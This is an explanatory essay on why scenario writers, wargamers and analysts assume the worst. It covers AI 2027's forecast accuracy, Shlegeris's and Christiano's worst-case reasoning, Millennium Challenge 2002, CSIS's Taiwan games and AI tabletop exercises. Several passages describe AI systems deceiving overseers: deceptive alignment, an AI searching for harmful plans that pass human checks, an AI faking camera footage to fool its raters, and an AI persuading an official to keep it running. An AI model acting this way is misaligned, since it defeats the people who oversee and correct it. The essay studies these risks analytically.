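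The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total chance first passes 50%. A story with one timeline has to pick a date, and the most likely year is a sensible choice. But this forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the year in the title is wrong, which few readers would guess from a vivid story set in that year.

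The early date doesn't look like an attempt to reassure doubters either, because sceptics find a near date harder to believe than a distant one. It may be most persuasive to people who already take AI seriously but think they have plenty of time. The forecasters also say they made concrete predictions partly so that everyone could later see who was right, and they have published scores that embarrassed them, which an advocate would have little reason to publish.

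### How the forecast has done

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that by February 2026, progress on *AI 2027*'s quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a development that the scenario placed ten months after publication would take about fifteen. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but they think it is fairer to average within each category first.

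Individual results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, such as the one that AI agents would look impressive in advertisements but struggle to find regular users. By July 2026, a preliminary update had raised the overall figure to about 75%.

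In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't provide that much speedup until five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model, built less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup this large by November.

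The scenario can be too fast on one measure and too slow on the other because the two measures cover different things. The 65% and 75% mostly describe test scores, revenue, computing power and similar quantities. The November estimate concerns how much AI is accelerating AI research, which drives the rest of the plot. That estimate is also much less precise. METR would not have been surprised if total progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the lower end could eliminate the five-month lead.

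Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts in response to the estimate. All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In the same post they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Green-Lowe's charge would be easier to make against this post than against the original scenario, because the post puts the forecast and the demand side by side, though readers can at least tell the two apart.

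Other forecasters mostly made the opposite mistake to the one in the scenario's 2025 numbers. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most people had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) were furthest off. Readers who dismissed *AI 2027* in April 2025 because its AI sounded too capable were relying on an intuition that has since predicted AI progress poorly.

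This record is good evidence that the authors were trying to predict AI's abilities and did so fairly well. It is much weaker evidence about the takeover, because none of the graded predictions tested whether an AI would turn against its developer or whether the developer could stop it. The closest evidence about real defenders comes from METR, which reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents had gaps. This makes OpenBrain's imperfect defences easier to believe than those of an exemplary company.

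## When is it right to assume the worst?

A scenario writer may give the AI great abilities because that is the correct assumption for any audience. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris lists six reasons for assuming that things go badly, and says he had confused two of them until a few days before writing the post.

Mary Phuong, who discussed the post with Shlegeris, proposed asking separately when you should believe that things will go badly and when you should work on the cases where they do, whether or not you expect them. For example, a captain who checks the lifeboats in harbour may still expect a calm crossing.

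### When things probably will go badly

Suppose ten clever people check every plan an AI system proposes, and one possible plan in 10,000 would both do great harm and get past them. If the system picked plans at random, the chance of harm from each would be 0.01%. But a hostile system will search for such a plan, and if it searches well enough, the chance is close to 100%. Shlegeris calls this being "optimized against" and thinks it justifies looking for nearly infallible defences.

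This is the best argument for including capable attackers in a scenario, and it doesn't depend on readers being sceptical. It does assume that the system is hostile and good at searching. The faulty scheduler in the first blackout draft is neither, since it just habitually supplies its own servers first. A writer who wants to replace it with an ingenious saboteur for this reason must first explain why the system would be hostile.

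Things can also go badly without an opponent. Someone who dials a random number hoping to reach a friend will almost certainly fail, though nobody arranged the numbers to prevent it. Shlegeris's AI example comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, who argue that "there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment". (A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training only because that serves its other aims.) They claim only that the training process is likely to come across a deceptive system, not that it is looking for one.

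Shlegeris had confused these two reasons, and the difference matters for deciding which research is worthwhile. Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 100 models, 50 of which are dangerous. A technique that rules out 45 of the dangerous models leaves 5 among 55, so it cuts the chance of a dangerous model from 50% to 9%. Suppose instead that a hostile system has 50 ways to pass its safety tests, and a technique blocks 45 of them. The system can use one of the other five, so the technique achieves very little. A researcher who treats the training process as an adversary may therefore reject a technique that would cut the risk to 9%.

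Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, suggested a more ordinary reason for pessimism: people generally plan too optimistically. If a power company expects its crew to take over the grid within an hour, but the crew needed four hours in each of the last five drills, it is better to assume four hours. This is a reason to write weaker defenders rather than stronger attackers, so it counts against the exemplary company in the last blackout draft.

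### The eavesdropper

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a secret key. Its inventors asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. As Shlegeris explains, cryptographers can assume such an eavesdropper and still agree that usually nobody is listening, because they aren't predicting one. A method that works against someone who reads everything also works against someone who reads half the messages, or none. If no such method exists, cryptographers learn that people must keep eavesdroppers off the line by other means. LessWrong's *Security mindset* page gives a related rule, that a security argument should make as few assumptions as possible because each is another chance to be wrong.

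Alignment researchers make similar assumptions. Shlegeris mentions a training method whose developers assume they will have no tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. They expect to have some, but want a method that doesn't rely on them. Others look for safety techniques that a company could use without falling behind its rivals, although they don't believe governments will completely fail to coordinate.

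Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, uses worst-case assumptions to evaluate training methods. For each method, Christiano looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the method. In an early example, people train an AI by rating predicted videos of what its plans would lead to. The AI finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows the raters false but pleasing footage. Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and rejects the method without settling the question. Because the story only has to show that a plausible failure exists, it is useful even if no skeptic reads it.

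The worst case can also be easier to study, because thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than working out how it behaves in practice. Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. The stories still have to be possible. One was impossible because it had an AI simulating the physical world in complete detail, including the computer it was running on, but a more modest version of the story raised the same difficulty. If every method seems doomed, Christiano may add an assumption about the world and drop the stories that violate it.

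In 2026, ARC, the research centre that Christiano founded, described how a worst case had forced a change of plan. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. In the worst case, a neural network could be scrambled this way, and analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to change the situation, as a cryptographer does on finding that no cipher will work, by watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms.

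Worst-case assumptions tend to pair a capable attacker with weak defences. The cryptographer lets the attacker read every message, and the alignment researchers assume people won't have tools and treaties that they may well have. The case for assuming the worst is therefore no reason to write strong defenders. If a scenario pits a capable attacker against an exemplary company, the writer must have had some other reason for making the company exemplary, and the even-then argument is an obvious candidate.

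### Where effort makes the most difference

A researcher may also study bad outcomes because work on them does the most good. Shlegeris asks the reader to suppose that humanity's chance of success depends on how far alignment progress exceeds the difficulty of the problem, along an S-shaped logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, where success and doom (an AI catastrophe) are equally likely. Each unit of progress multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Here is what happens if a project doubles the odds of success:

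| Chance of doom before | Chance of doom after | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

Suppose an optimist thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy, in which case the chance of doom is 1%, and a 20% chance that it is hard, in which case the chance of doom is 50%. The overall chance of doom is then 10.8%. A project that doubles the odds of avoiding doom only if alignment is easy reduces the overall risk by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 percentage points. One that doubles them only if alignment is hard reduces it by 0.2 × 16.7 = 3.3 points, about eight times as much. The optimist should therefore work on the hard case, despite expecting alignment to be easy. According to Shlegeris, many prominent alignment researchers think doom is much less likely than 50%, and for this reason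 they often study scenarios that are worse than they expect.

A pessimist should do the opposite. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the situation carries a 99% risk of doom, and a 20% chance that it carries a 50% risk. A project for the first case lowers the overall chance of doom by about 0.8 percentage points, and one for the second lowers it by about 3.3. Yudkowsky made this argument in a dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), in which an investor begs a security expert to advise a careless drone company. The expert replies that tactful advice might improve the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1. The company would be five times as likely to succeed, but its chance would still round to 0.0%. A project with a 15% chance would be worth helping, because good advice might raise that to 30% or even 80%.

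The calculation assumes that a project improves the odds equally in every case and that nobody else is working on the problem. If most researchers have already moved to the coin-flip case, work on a neglected case may achieve more. But the argument is hard to use in defense of the last blackout draft. If even an exemplary company would almost always lose, more care would achieve little, and a researcher looking for useful work should study a company that doesn't read its logs.

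Some failures deserve attention only because there are so many of them. Shlegeris imagines a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI's training data and poisoning the data. That isn't very likely, but there may be a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. If each of 100 independent failures has a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Preventing any single failure lowers that by only 0.3 points, so the work is worthwhile only if people can prevent many of them with little effort each. Shlegeris calls this approach "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will.

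### "That's far-fetched"

A writer's answer to this objection should depend on why they assumed the worst. Shlegeris suggests a reply for every reason except over-optimistic planning, and the obvious reply there is to point to how similar plans have turned out.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | It would be a strange thing to do, but something is searching for strange things to do | Nothing is searching, or the harmful action doesn't exist or is too hard to find |
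| Most possibilities are bad | No, it's about as likely as I say, so let's compare estimates | Evidence that good outcomes are common |
| People plan too optimistically | Look at how similar plans turned out | A good record for plans of this kind |
| You want a general solution | Agreed, but a solution to this would work in easier cases too | Proof that the assumption makes the problem impossible |
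| Effort matters most in bad cases | Agreed, but this is where work changes the most | Evidence that work changes little there |
| Many small failures need preventing | Agreed, but let's prevent it anyway | A cost greater than the benefit |

One reviewer on LessWrong called the post "relatively banal" and a list with "no clear through-line". The reviewer thought Shlegeris had only touched on the logistic curve, had tacked on the planning fallacy, and had listed things to say in an argument without explaining the deeper differences between the reasons. Another reviewer said the post had cleared up a confusion they hadn't known they had. LessWrong's users ranked it 47th in their vote on the posts of 2021, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*.

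The first reviewer is right that no single principle unites the list. Phuong's distinction supplies part of one, since the first three reasons in the table are grounds for expecting trouble and the next two are grounds for working on it. The small failures fit less neatly, because nobody expects any particular one, yet the 39% is a belief about all of them together. The differences between the reasons matter beyond how to argue for them, because different evidence defeats each one. A survey showing that eavesdroppers are rare wouldn't weaken the cryptographer's reason for assuming one, but a finding that half of all trained models are safe would refute the claim that nearly all of them are dangerous.

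### One reason mistaken for another

A reader who doesn't know why a writer assumed the worst can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Both the optimist and the pessimist above have reason to write about a world with a 50% chance of doom. A reader who takes 50% for the writer's own forecast will greatly overestimate the optimist's (10.8%) and greatly underestimate the pessimist's (89.2%). Someone who takes the terrorist among the labellers as a prediction will dismiss it, and may dismiss the other 99 failures too. A company that mistakes ordinary over-optimism for an opponent may search for a saboteur when it only needed a longer schedule.

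*Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of accounts of how AI could cause catastrophe, includes a note to prevent this kind of misreading. According to the note, the reviewers judged each account by how well it helps researchers choose projects, and readers shouldn't take their comments as an overall verdict.

The British government's plans for pandemic flu show what happens when people misread a worst-case assumption. Planners used a "reasonable worst case" in which half the population fell ill and 2.5% of those people died, or 750,000 deaths in a country of 60 million. A planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that planners left out the effect of countermeasures because they couldn't predict it, and that much more serious pandemics were possible. So the number was neither a forecast nor an upper limit. Hilton told Parliament in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*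 that planners had based the scenario on what was challenging yet reasonable to plan for, rather than only on how bad a pandemic could be.

Swine flu arrived in 2009 and killed 457 people in the UK (Williams, 2010). A document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) records that many people had misunderstood the word "reasonable", and warns that planning assumptions "are not a prediction". The official review, *The 2009 influenza pandemic* (Hine, 2010), judged the response proportionate and effective overall. But several contributors told Hine that switching from a plan for a worse pandemic to a more proportionate response had been hard, and that containment measures may have stayed in place too long. Doshi went further in *How should we plan for pandemics*, arguing that years of preparing for the worst had led officials to treat the outbreak as an unfolding disaster.

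One mild pandemic doesn't prove the planners were wrong to prepare for a severe one. But the cryptographer's argument works less well for flu than for secret messages. Encryption costs little if nobody is listening, whereas testing, tracing and handing out preventive drugs cost a lot even if the disease is mild. The UK spent £1.2 billion on swine flu, more than half of it in advance on vaccine contracts and stockpiles.

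A plan for the worst flu also may not cover a different virus. UK planners assumed close to the worst about flu, the disease they expected, but almost the best about a coronavirus. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, the member introducing a report on extreme risks recalled hearing from officials that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 people in the UK.

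## How do the purposes of military wargames shape their enemies?

Pandemic planners can specify in advance how many people a virus will make ill, because a virus makes no decisions. A human enemy can change plans in response to a defence, so military planners often ask someone to play the enemy in a wargame. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of Pentagon wargaming by the US Congress's audit office, defines wargames as representations of conflict in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. Unlike military exercises, wargames don't move real troops or ships.

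A sponsor, usually the office with a problem to solve, asks for the game and generally pays for it. Designers write a scenario and rules. Most games have a Blue team, which plays the home side, and a Red team, which plays the enemy. Umpires (the "white cell" or "control") decide what happens when the teams meet, using their own judgement or a table of odds. Afterwards the organisers write a report, which the sponsor can use or ignore.

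Suppose a navy office wants to buy a new patrol ship and sponsors a wargame about keeping a strait open. The office can bias the game at almost every step without lying. If it asks how best to use the new ships, the answer can't be "don't buy them". If the scenario gives Blue two weeks' warning, every ship is in position before Red moves. Red players who have studied the enemy's manuals may follow them more faithfully than the enemy would.

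The umpires' table of hit probabilities may matter more than anything the players do. If Red fires 40 missiles, about four hit when each has a 10% chance of getting through, and about ten hit when the chance is 25%. Nobody has fired these missiles at these ships, so an honest umpire could defend either number. The office can also have the report focus on the ships that survived. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), which grew out of discussions between a navy research centre and the Naval War College, divides a game into ten elements that can each go wrong, including the objectives, the database, the players and the audience.

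The right enemy for a wargame depends on the game's purpose. Appleget, Kline and Burks distinguish educational and experiential games, which should produce a better player, from analytic games, which should produce findings for a sponsor. In educational and experiential games, Red (the enemy side) can be weaker or stronger than any real enemy if that teaches the lesson. For example, a Red that always walks into the same ambush is fine for teaching ambushes. In an analytic game, Red has to be free to do what the real enemy might do, including actions that ruin the sponsor's plan.

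Some sponsors use wargames to persuade, and the design of Red, the enemy side, then depends on the conclusion they want. An office that wants to show its new doctrine works needs a Red that loses. An office that wants more patrol ships needs a Red strong enough to beat the present fleet but not the enlarged one.

### The fleet that sank in ten minutes

Millennium Challenge 2002 is the best-documented case of a sponsor's needs reshaping an enemy. US Joint Forces Command ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002, with more than 13,500 people and a budget of $250 million. The command was testing "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly by combining better information with military, diplomatic and economic pressure. Congress had told it to combine live troops with computer simulation. In the scenario, set in 2007, Blue, the US side, had to defeat a rogue general in a country resembling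 Iran or Iraq.

According to the exercise directive, the purpose was to "demonstrate and assess" this concept. These aims conflict, because the exercise can assess the concept only if Blue is able to fail, and a failure would spoil the demonstration.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. He already had reason to be wary, because in an earlier game, Unified Vision 2001, the umpires told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. Blue's commander never knew where the missiles were, but the umpires had assumed that future sensors would find them. War on the Rocks reports that the command then told Congress the game had corroborated its ideas, and that when Van Riper objected, he was promised "a free play and honest exercise" the next year.

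Van Riper described what happened instead in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which stayed secret for over twenty years. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), one of the Archive's researchers requested the document in 2013 and received a partly censored copy eleven years later.

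Blue sent Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July and ignored Red's offers to talk. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did and decided to strike first. He knew the Americans would be listening to his radios and phones, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and used flashing lights from control towers to send aircraft off. On 26 July about two thirds of the aircraft he planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue didn't react. The next morning a second group of amphibious ships came through the straits.

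Red attacked with missiles from commercial ships and from aircraft that kept radio silence. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes. The controllers then cut the losses to four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that they based this number on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (JTF is the joint task force, Blue's command).

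Van Riper's report also records a fault that had helped Red. The linked simulations had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile from the results and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer, the cruiser *Antietam*.

### Restrictions on Red

The restart was one of many interventions, some of which came before the fighting began. Van Riper listed them, usually with the reason the controllers gave him, and rated how much each would damage the assessment.

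| Intervention | Controllers' reason | Van Riper's rating of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Red may not attack Blue's forces as they arrive in the 17 days before the start | Blue could not revise its orders in that time | Moderate |
| Red may not start major attacks at night | Too few staff for play around the clock | Significant |
| Red may not use chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's general | Significant |
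| Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate |
| The exercise director takes over Red's main decisions from 29 July | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings, which had to match live events | Very significant |

The night rule changed twice in its first days. One version read "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may." The two sides' equipment also had to meet different standards. Red had to document each weapon in detail and show that its country could reasonably own it by 2007. Blue fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than the US Navy could have had, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

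On 29 July the controllers told Red's surviving air-defence and missile units to turn on their radars so that Blue could find and bomb them, and planned to switch off any that were left. Blue also wanted to kill Red's general but could not find him, so from 5 August the controllers scripted his location each day until he died, as scheduled, on 9 August. Van Riper gave up command of Red and stayed on as an adviser.

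He was fairly careful about what this proved. The surrender of the islands, for example, could mean that the designers had made Red too strong, that Blue's intelligence system had failed, or that the simulation had left Red with too many troops. But he firmly concluded that nobody could use scripted events to judge the concept.

### Why the organisers did it

General Buck Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September 2002, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that the fleet had been sunk, but said it should never have been "right sitting off the shore", since a navy would normally fight from over the horizon. The live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes, and their simulated counterparts had been moved to match. The organisers had also switched off the ships'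 simulated self-defence systems, because these kept shooting at airliners and merchant ships.

The live troops explain many of the other restrictions. Kernan had the large transport aircraft for only 36 hours. He said that in a real war Blue would have waited for poison gas to clear or landed somewhere else, but in the exercise it could do neither. Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, similarly told Jones that the live exercises could not have gone ahead realistically without the carrier group. Dawn quotes an official who said in 2002 that both sides were constrained.

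These are good reasons for refloating the ships. A game that ends in its first week wastes the time of thousands of people, and the umpires could have learned more by continuing. Kernan's account of the ships' positions also weakens any claim that Red would have sunk a real fleet. The naval officer's recalculation doesn't resolve that problem, because it removed the air-launched missiles but left the ships where they were.

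But a shortage of aircraft doesn't show that Blue could have landed against a Red that was still trying to stop it. The command could have reported the sinking as the result of the test and treated the landings as training. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand. He said that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward and that one of the others "ain't ready yet". He also wished he had never used the words "free play". U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, however, calls the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Jones found that the 752-page report describes the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful".

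The blackout writer made the attacker stronger after each new defence because the story had to end in a blackout, whereas Joint Forces Command weakened the enemy because it needed the landings to happen. Van Riper complained that the controllers built most encounters "backward" from the conclusion they wanted, as the blackout writer did. Knowing which ending the sponsor or writer needed can therefore help a reader guess whether an enemy was strengthened or weakened to produce it.

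### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

Millennium Challenge was unusually large, but the pressures on it are common in wargames. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) draws on more than thirty years of running games to describe how senior people spoil them. The "witches" are the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor.

Most senior leaders who interfere with wargames mean well. Downes-Martin argues that they may once have been experts, but years of managing have weakened their skills without reducing their confidence. He watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while playing in it, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored it. In another game, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative overruled the director and changed the design halfway through, which made it impossible to compare what happened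 before and after the change.

Other interference comes from a conflict of interest. Downes-Martin says sponsors all too often arrive with a solution and look for a problem to fit it, or with an answer they want to promote. He borrows a list of conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, their careers were under pressure, and nobody expected to reproduce their experiments exactly. He thinks all of these may apply to the people behind any important wargame. They can also apply to the writer of an AI takeover scenario, who has usually made up their mind about the danger and is describing an event that nobody can rerun.

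His remedy is to interview the sponsor before designing anything. The director should ask what the sponsor wants, why they want it, why they don't have it yet, and when they are leaving their post. The second question matters most here, because the director uses it to find out whom the sponsor hopes to influence and by when. If the sponsor names a budget committee, the director can infer a lot about the kind of Red the sponsor would like. If superiors still insist on a change during play, the director should record who asked for it and how it probably affected the results.

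Downes-Martin relies on his own experience and doesn't count spoiled games. GAO also interviewed people across the Pentagon, its research centres and its contractors. People in each group said that wargames are to some degree vulnerable to bias, such as a design that will probably lead to a foregone conclusion. Staff who work for the sponsor may want to spare it embarrassment, while contractors may want another contract. One military command told GAO it suspected that an aerospace company had used a game it was running to promote systems it sold. Officials at the Naval War College said they could resist such pressure because their sponsors weren't their bosses.

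GAO didn't estimate how often bias changes a result, and poor records would have made that difficult. Organisations store their reports in separate systems or don't record results at all, and several officials who worked on wargames had never heard of the Pentagon's central repository. An official who sees one encouraging game therefore can't tell how many discouraging ones there were, unlike Milgrom's buyer, who knew how many items the salesman was holding back.

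The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations in 2023. GAO's tracking page lists only three as implemented, all concerning the training and qualifications of wargamers. The recommendations to assess the use of outside providers and to share data from past games are still open.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, was more open about how its wargame worked than Joint Forces Command was. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports on 24 runs of a game about a Chinese landing on Taiwan in 2026. Teams of experts played China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, each turn covered three and a half days, most games simulated three to four weeks, and a set of rules determined the outcomes of battles.

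The designers based their main scenario on the assumptions they considered most likely, then varied these to make pessimistic and optimistic versions. They also tried a case in which Taiwan fights alone and an especially bleak one called "Ragnarok". Their report discusses the assumptions about each side's forces, how fast they mobilise, when they may shoot, what their weapons can do, and how competent they are.

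In most scenarios the invasion failed and Taiwan stayed autonomous. But according to CSIS's summary, American and allied forces lost tens of thousands of service members, along with hundreds of planes and dozens of ships. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) describes the full range of outcomes, from a quick Chinese defeat to a long stalemate to a Chinese victory.

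A reader can do much more with a set of games run under different assumptions than with a single story. For example, American aircraft depend on Japanese bases because other bases are too far from the fighting. A reader who doubts that Japan would allow this knows which results to distrust and can look at what happened under worse assumptions. If the invasion fails under nearly all the assumptions, a dispute about any one of them matters less. A critic can also see whether the designers favored one side. The blackout writer could have let readers make the same checks by publishing the version with the crude scheduler next to the one with the saboteur, and stating what each assumes about the company.

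Published assumptions can still be wrong. The best data on missiles and defences are secret, and officials told GAO that games without classified information can reach unrealistic results. Cancian and colleagues devote a section to why their results differ from those of the Pentagon's classified games. A reader may have to choose between a game with better data and one that outsiders can check.

CSIS later ran games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In some, the designers set how violent the confrontation was at the start, and in others the players chose. In CSIS's *Report Launch*, the organisers said that some of the teams that were free to choose went to a high level of violence while others found a way to limit it. The games with a fixed level can show what a violent blockade would do to Taiwan's electricity supply. Only the games where players chose give any evidence of whether people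 would let a blockade become violent, and that evidence is about experts in Washington rather than leaders in Beijing.

### Who plays the AI?

AI researchers have also adopted wargaming. The AI Futures Project drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants when it wrote *AI 2027*. It has now run more than 30. Each game has 8 to 14 players and lasts four hours. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

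Intelligence Rising is a similar game about countries and companies competing to build advanced AI. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) collect lessons from people who ran 43 sessions over four years. They report that races towards advanced AI are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and countries are hard to align.

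If all 43 sessions use the same basic rules, a recurring pattern may be a product of those rules. The people reporting the lessons also ran the games, so their expectations could have influenced both the play and what they remembered of it. The lessons may still be right, but the sessions are far from 43 independent pieces of evidence. A game run by a rival team under different rules would add more evidence than a 44th session.

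The enemy in an AI game is also hard to play realistically, a problem that military games mostly avoid. Van Riper was a general playing a general. Nobody can play a superhuman AI that well, because anyone who could think of everything it would do would also be superhuman. Suppose the AI's player announces, "I persuade the president's adviser to keep me running." An umpire who believes a superintelligence could persuade anyone will say it works. A stricter umpire will ask what the AI says to the adviser, and the player may not have a good answer. Whether the AI succeeds therefore depends on what the umpire already believed and how persuasive the human player can be.

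The designers could give the AI player advantages that people can supply. Ten players could work on the AI's moves while one person plays the company, or the AI team could have a day to plan each hour of the game. This would imitate an AI that thinks fast and runs in many copies, much like the attackers in Karnofsky's essay, but not one with ideas no human would have. Like CSIS, they could also run the game at several levels of ability and list the levels in the report.

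If ordinary people playing the AI find a plan that works against alert opponents under fair rules, that is a fairly strong argument that a workable plan exists, and a more capable AI could use the same one. If they fail, a more capable AI might still succeed, so a loss doesn't show that no such plan exists.

The game also distorts the human side. People who come to an exercise about dangerous AI are looking out for it and have nothing else to do for four hours, while a real official has many other problems that week and may never read the warning. Players can therefore defend better than real officials would, even though nobody has strengthened them to satisfy a skeptical reader. But they can also be more reckless, because nobody dies if they gamble, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

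### Why a result is not a probability

Most of the AI Futures Project's exercises end with superintelligence, but they don't show that superintelligence is likely, though it may be. They all start with a superhuman coder and a stolen model, so every result is conditional on reaching that point, just as the museum crew's 33% was conditional on the crew trying. The project started there because it was the last point in the scenario that felt anywhere near a robust prediction. Even as an estimate of what would happen from that point, the share of games that end with superintelligence is useful only if players choose as real leaders would and the umpires' rulings are right.

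The designers also decide how often to play each version. Suppose Taiwan's side wins 80% of games under base assumptions and 20% under pessimistic ones. If the designers play 6 base games and 18 pessimistic ones, Taiwan's side should win about 35% of them. If they play 18 base games and 6 pessimistic ones, it should win about 65%, even though its chances under each set of assumptions are the same. Designers have a good reason to play many pessimistic games, because they want to find out what could go wrong, but a headline that reports the overall share of wins presents it as a forecast.

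Repeating the same version of a game is of limited help. A side with an even chance of winning each game will win three in a row one time in eight. Players also learn between games, so the third may differ from the first because everyone now knows about the missiles on the merchant ships.

Officials told GAO that wargames are not predictive and that nobody should justify a major decision with just one. Becca Wasser, who runs the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, gives similar advice in Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. She recommends always pairing a game with other research, partly because two participants can take different lessons from the same game.

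Jeremy Sepinsky, CNA's lead wargame designer, thinks losing is more useful than winning. He says in Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?* that a win reveals one way to succeed among an infinite number of choices, and that it works only if everything lines up the same way again. A loss shows how a system is going to fail, so its owners can try to fix it. To learn from its loss in 2002, Blue would have had to work out how to spot an attack planned by courier and launched from merchant ships, and then let Van Riper try something else.

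## What happened when intelligence analysts planned for the worst case?

The officers who lost their fleet to Van Riper could ask him afterwards what he had been planning. Intelligence analysts can seldom ask their adversaries. They can photograph a bomber factory, but they have to guess how the adversary's leaders intend to use the bombers, and those intentions can change faster than anyone can build a factory. It is easier to estimate the most damage the bombers could do and warn about that.

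American analysts often planned for the worst case when they assessed the Soviet Union. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff describes two sets of estimates from 1946 to 1952. In one, analysts considered whether Soviet leaders intended to start a war. In the other, they worked out how the Soviet Union could attack the West, using worst-case figures and ignoring how likely an attack was. They usually set the imagined attack a year and a half to two years ahead, and moved the date later as the years passed.

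Garthoff explains that planning for the worst case seemed prudent because an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would supposedly bring only "over insurance". Analysts may also have a personal reason to assume the worst. They may have to explain a missed attack to a public inquiry, but if they predict an attack that never comes, they can say the warning prevented it.

### When a small chance is enough

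Suppose a government fears that an adversary has secret missiles that could destroy its bombers on the ground. Scattering the bombers among more airfields would cost $1 billion. If the missiles exist and the bombers stay put, the government expects to lose the equivalent of $50 billion. If scattering would prevent that whole loss, it is worth doing whenever

chance that the missiles exist × $50 billion > $1 billion

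or whenever the chance is above 2%. The analysts think it is 5%, so the government should scatter the bombers, even though there are probably no missiles.

Now suppose the analysts report 40% to be on the safe side. The government would have scattered the bombers anyway, so the exaggeration doesn't change that decision. But another office is using the same figure to decide whether to build a $10 billion missile shield for a naval base, whose loss would also cost $50 billion. The shield is worth building only if the chance is above 20%. At 40% it looks well worth building, but at 5% the government is paying $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2.5 billion.

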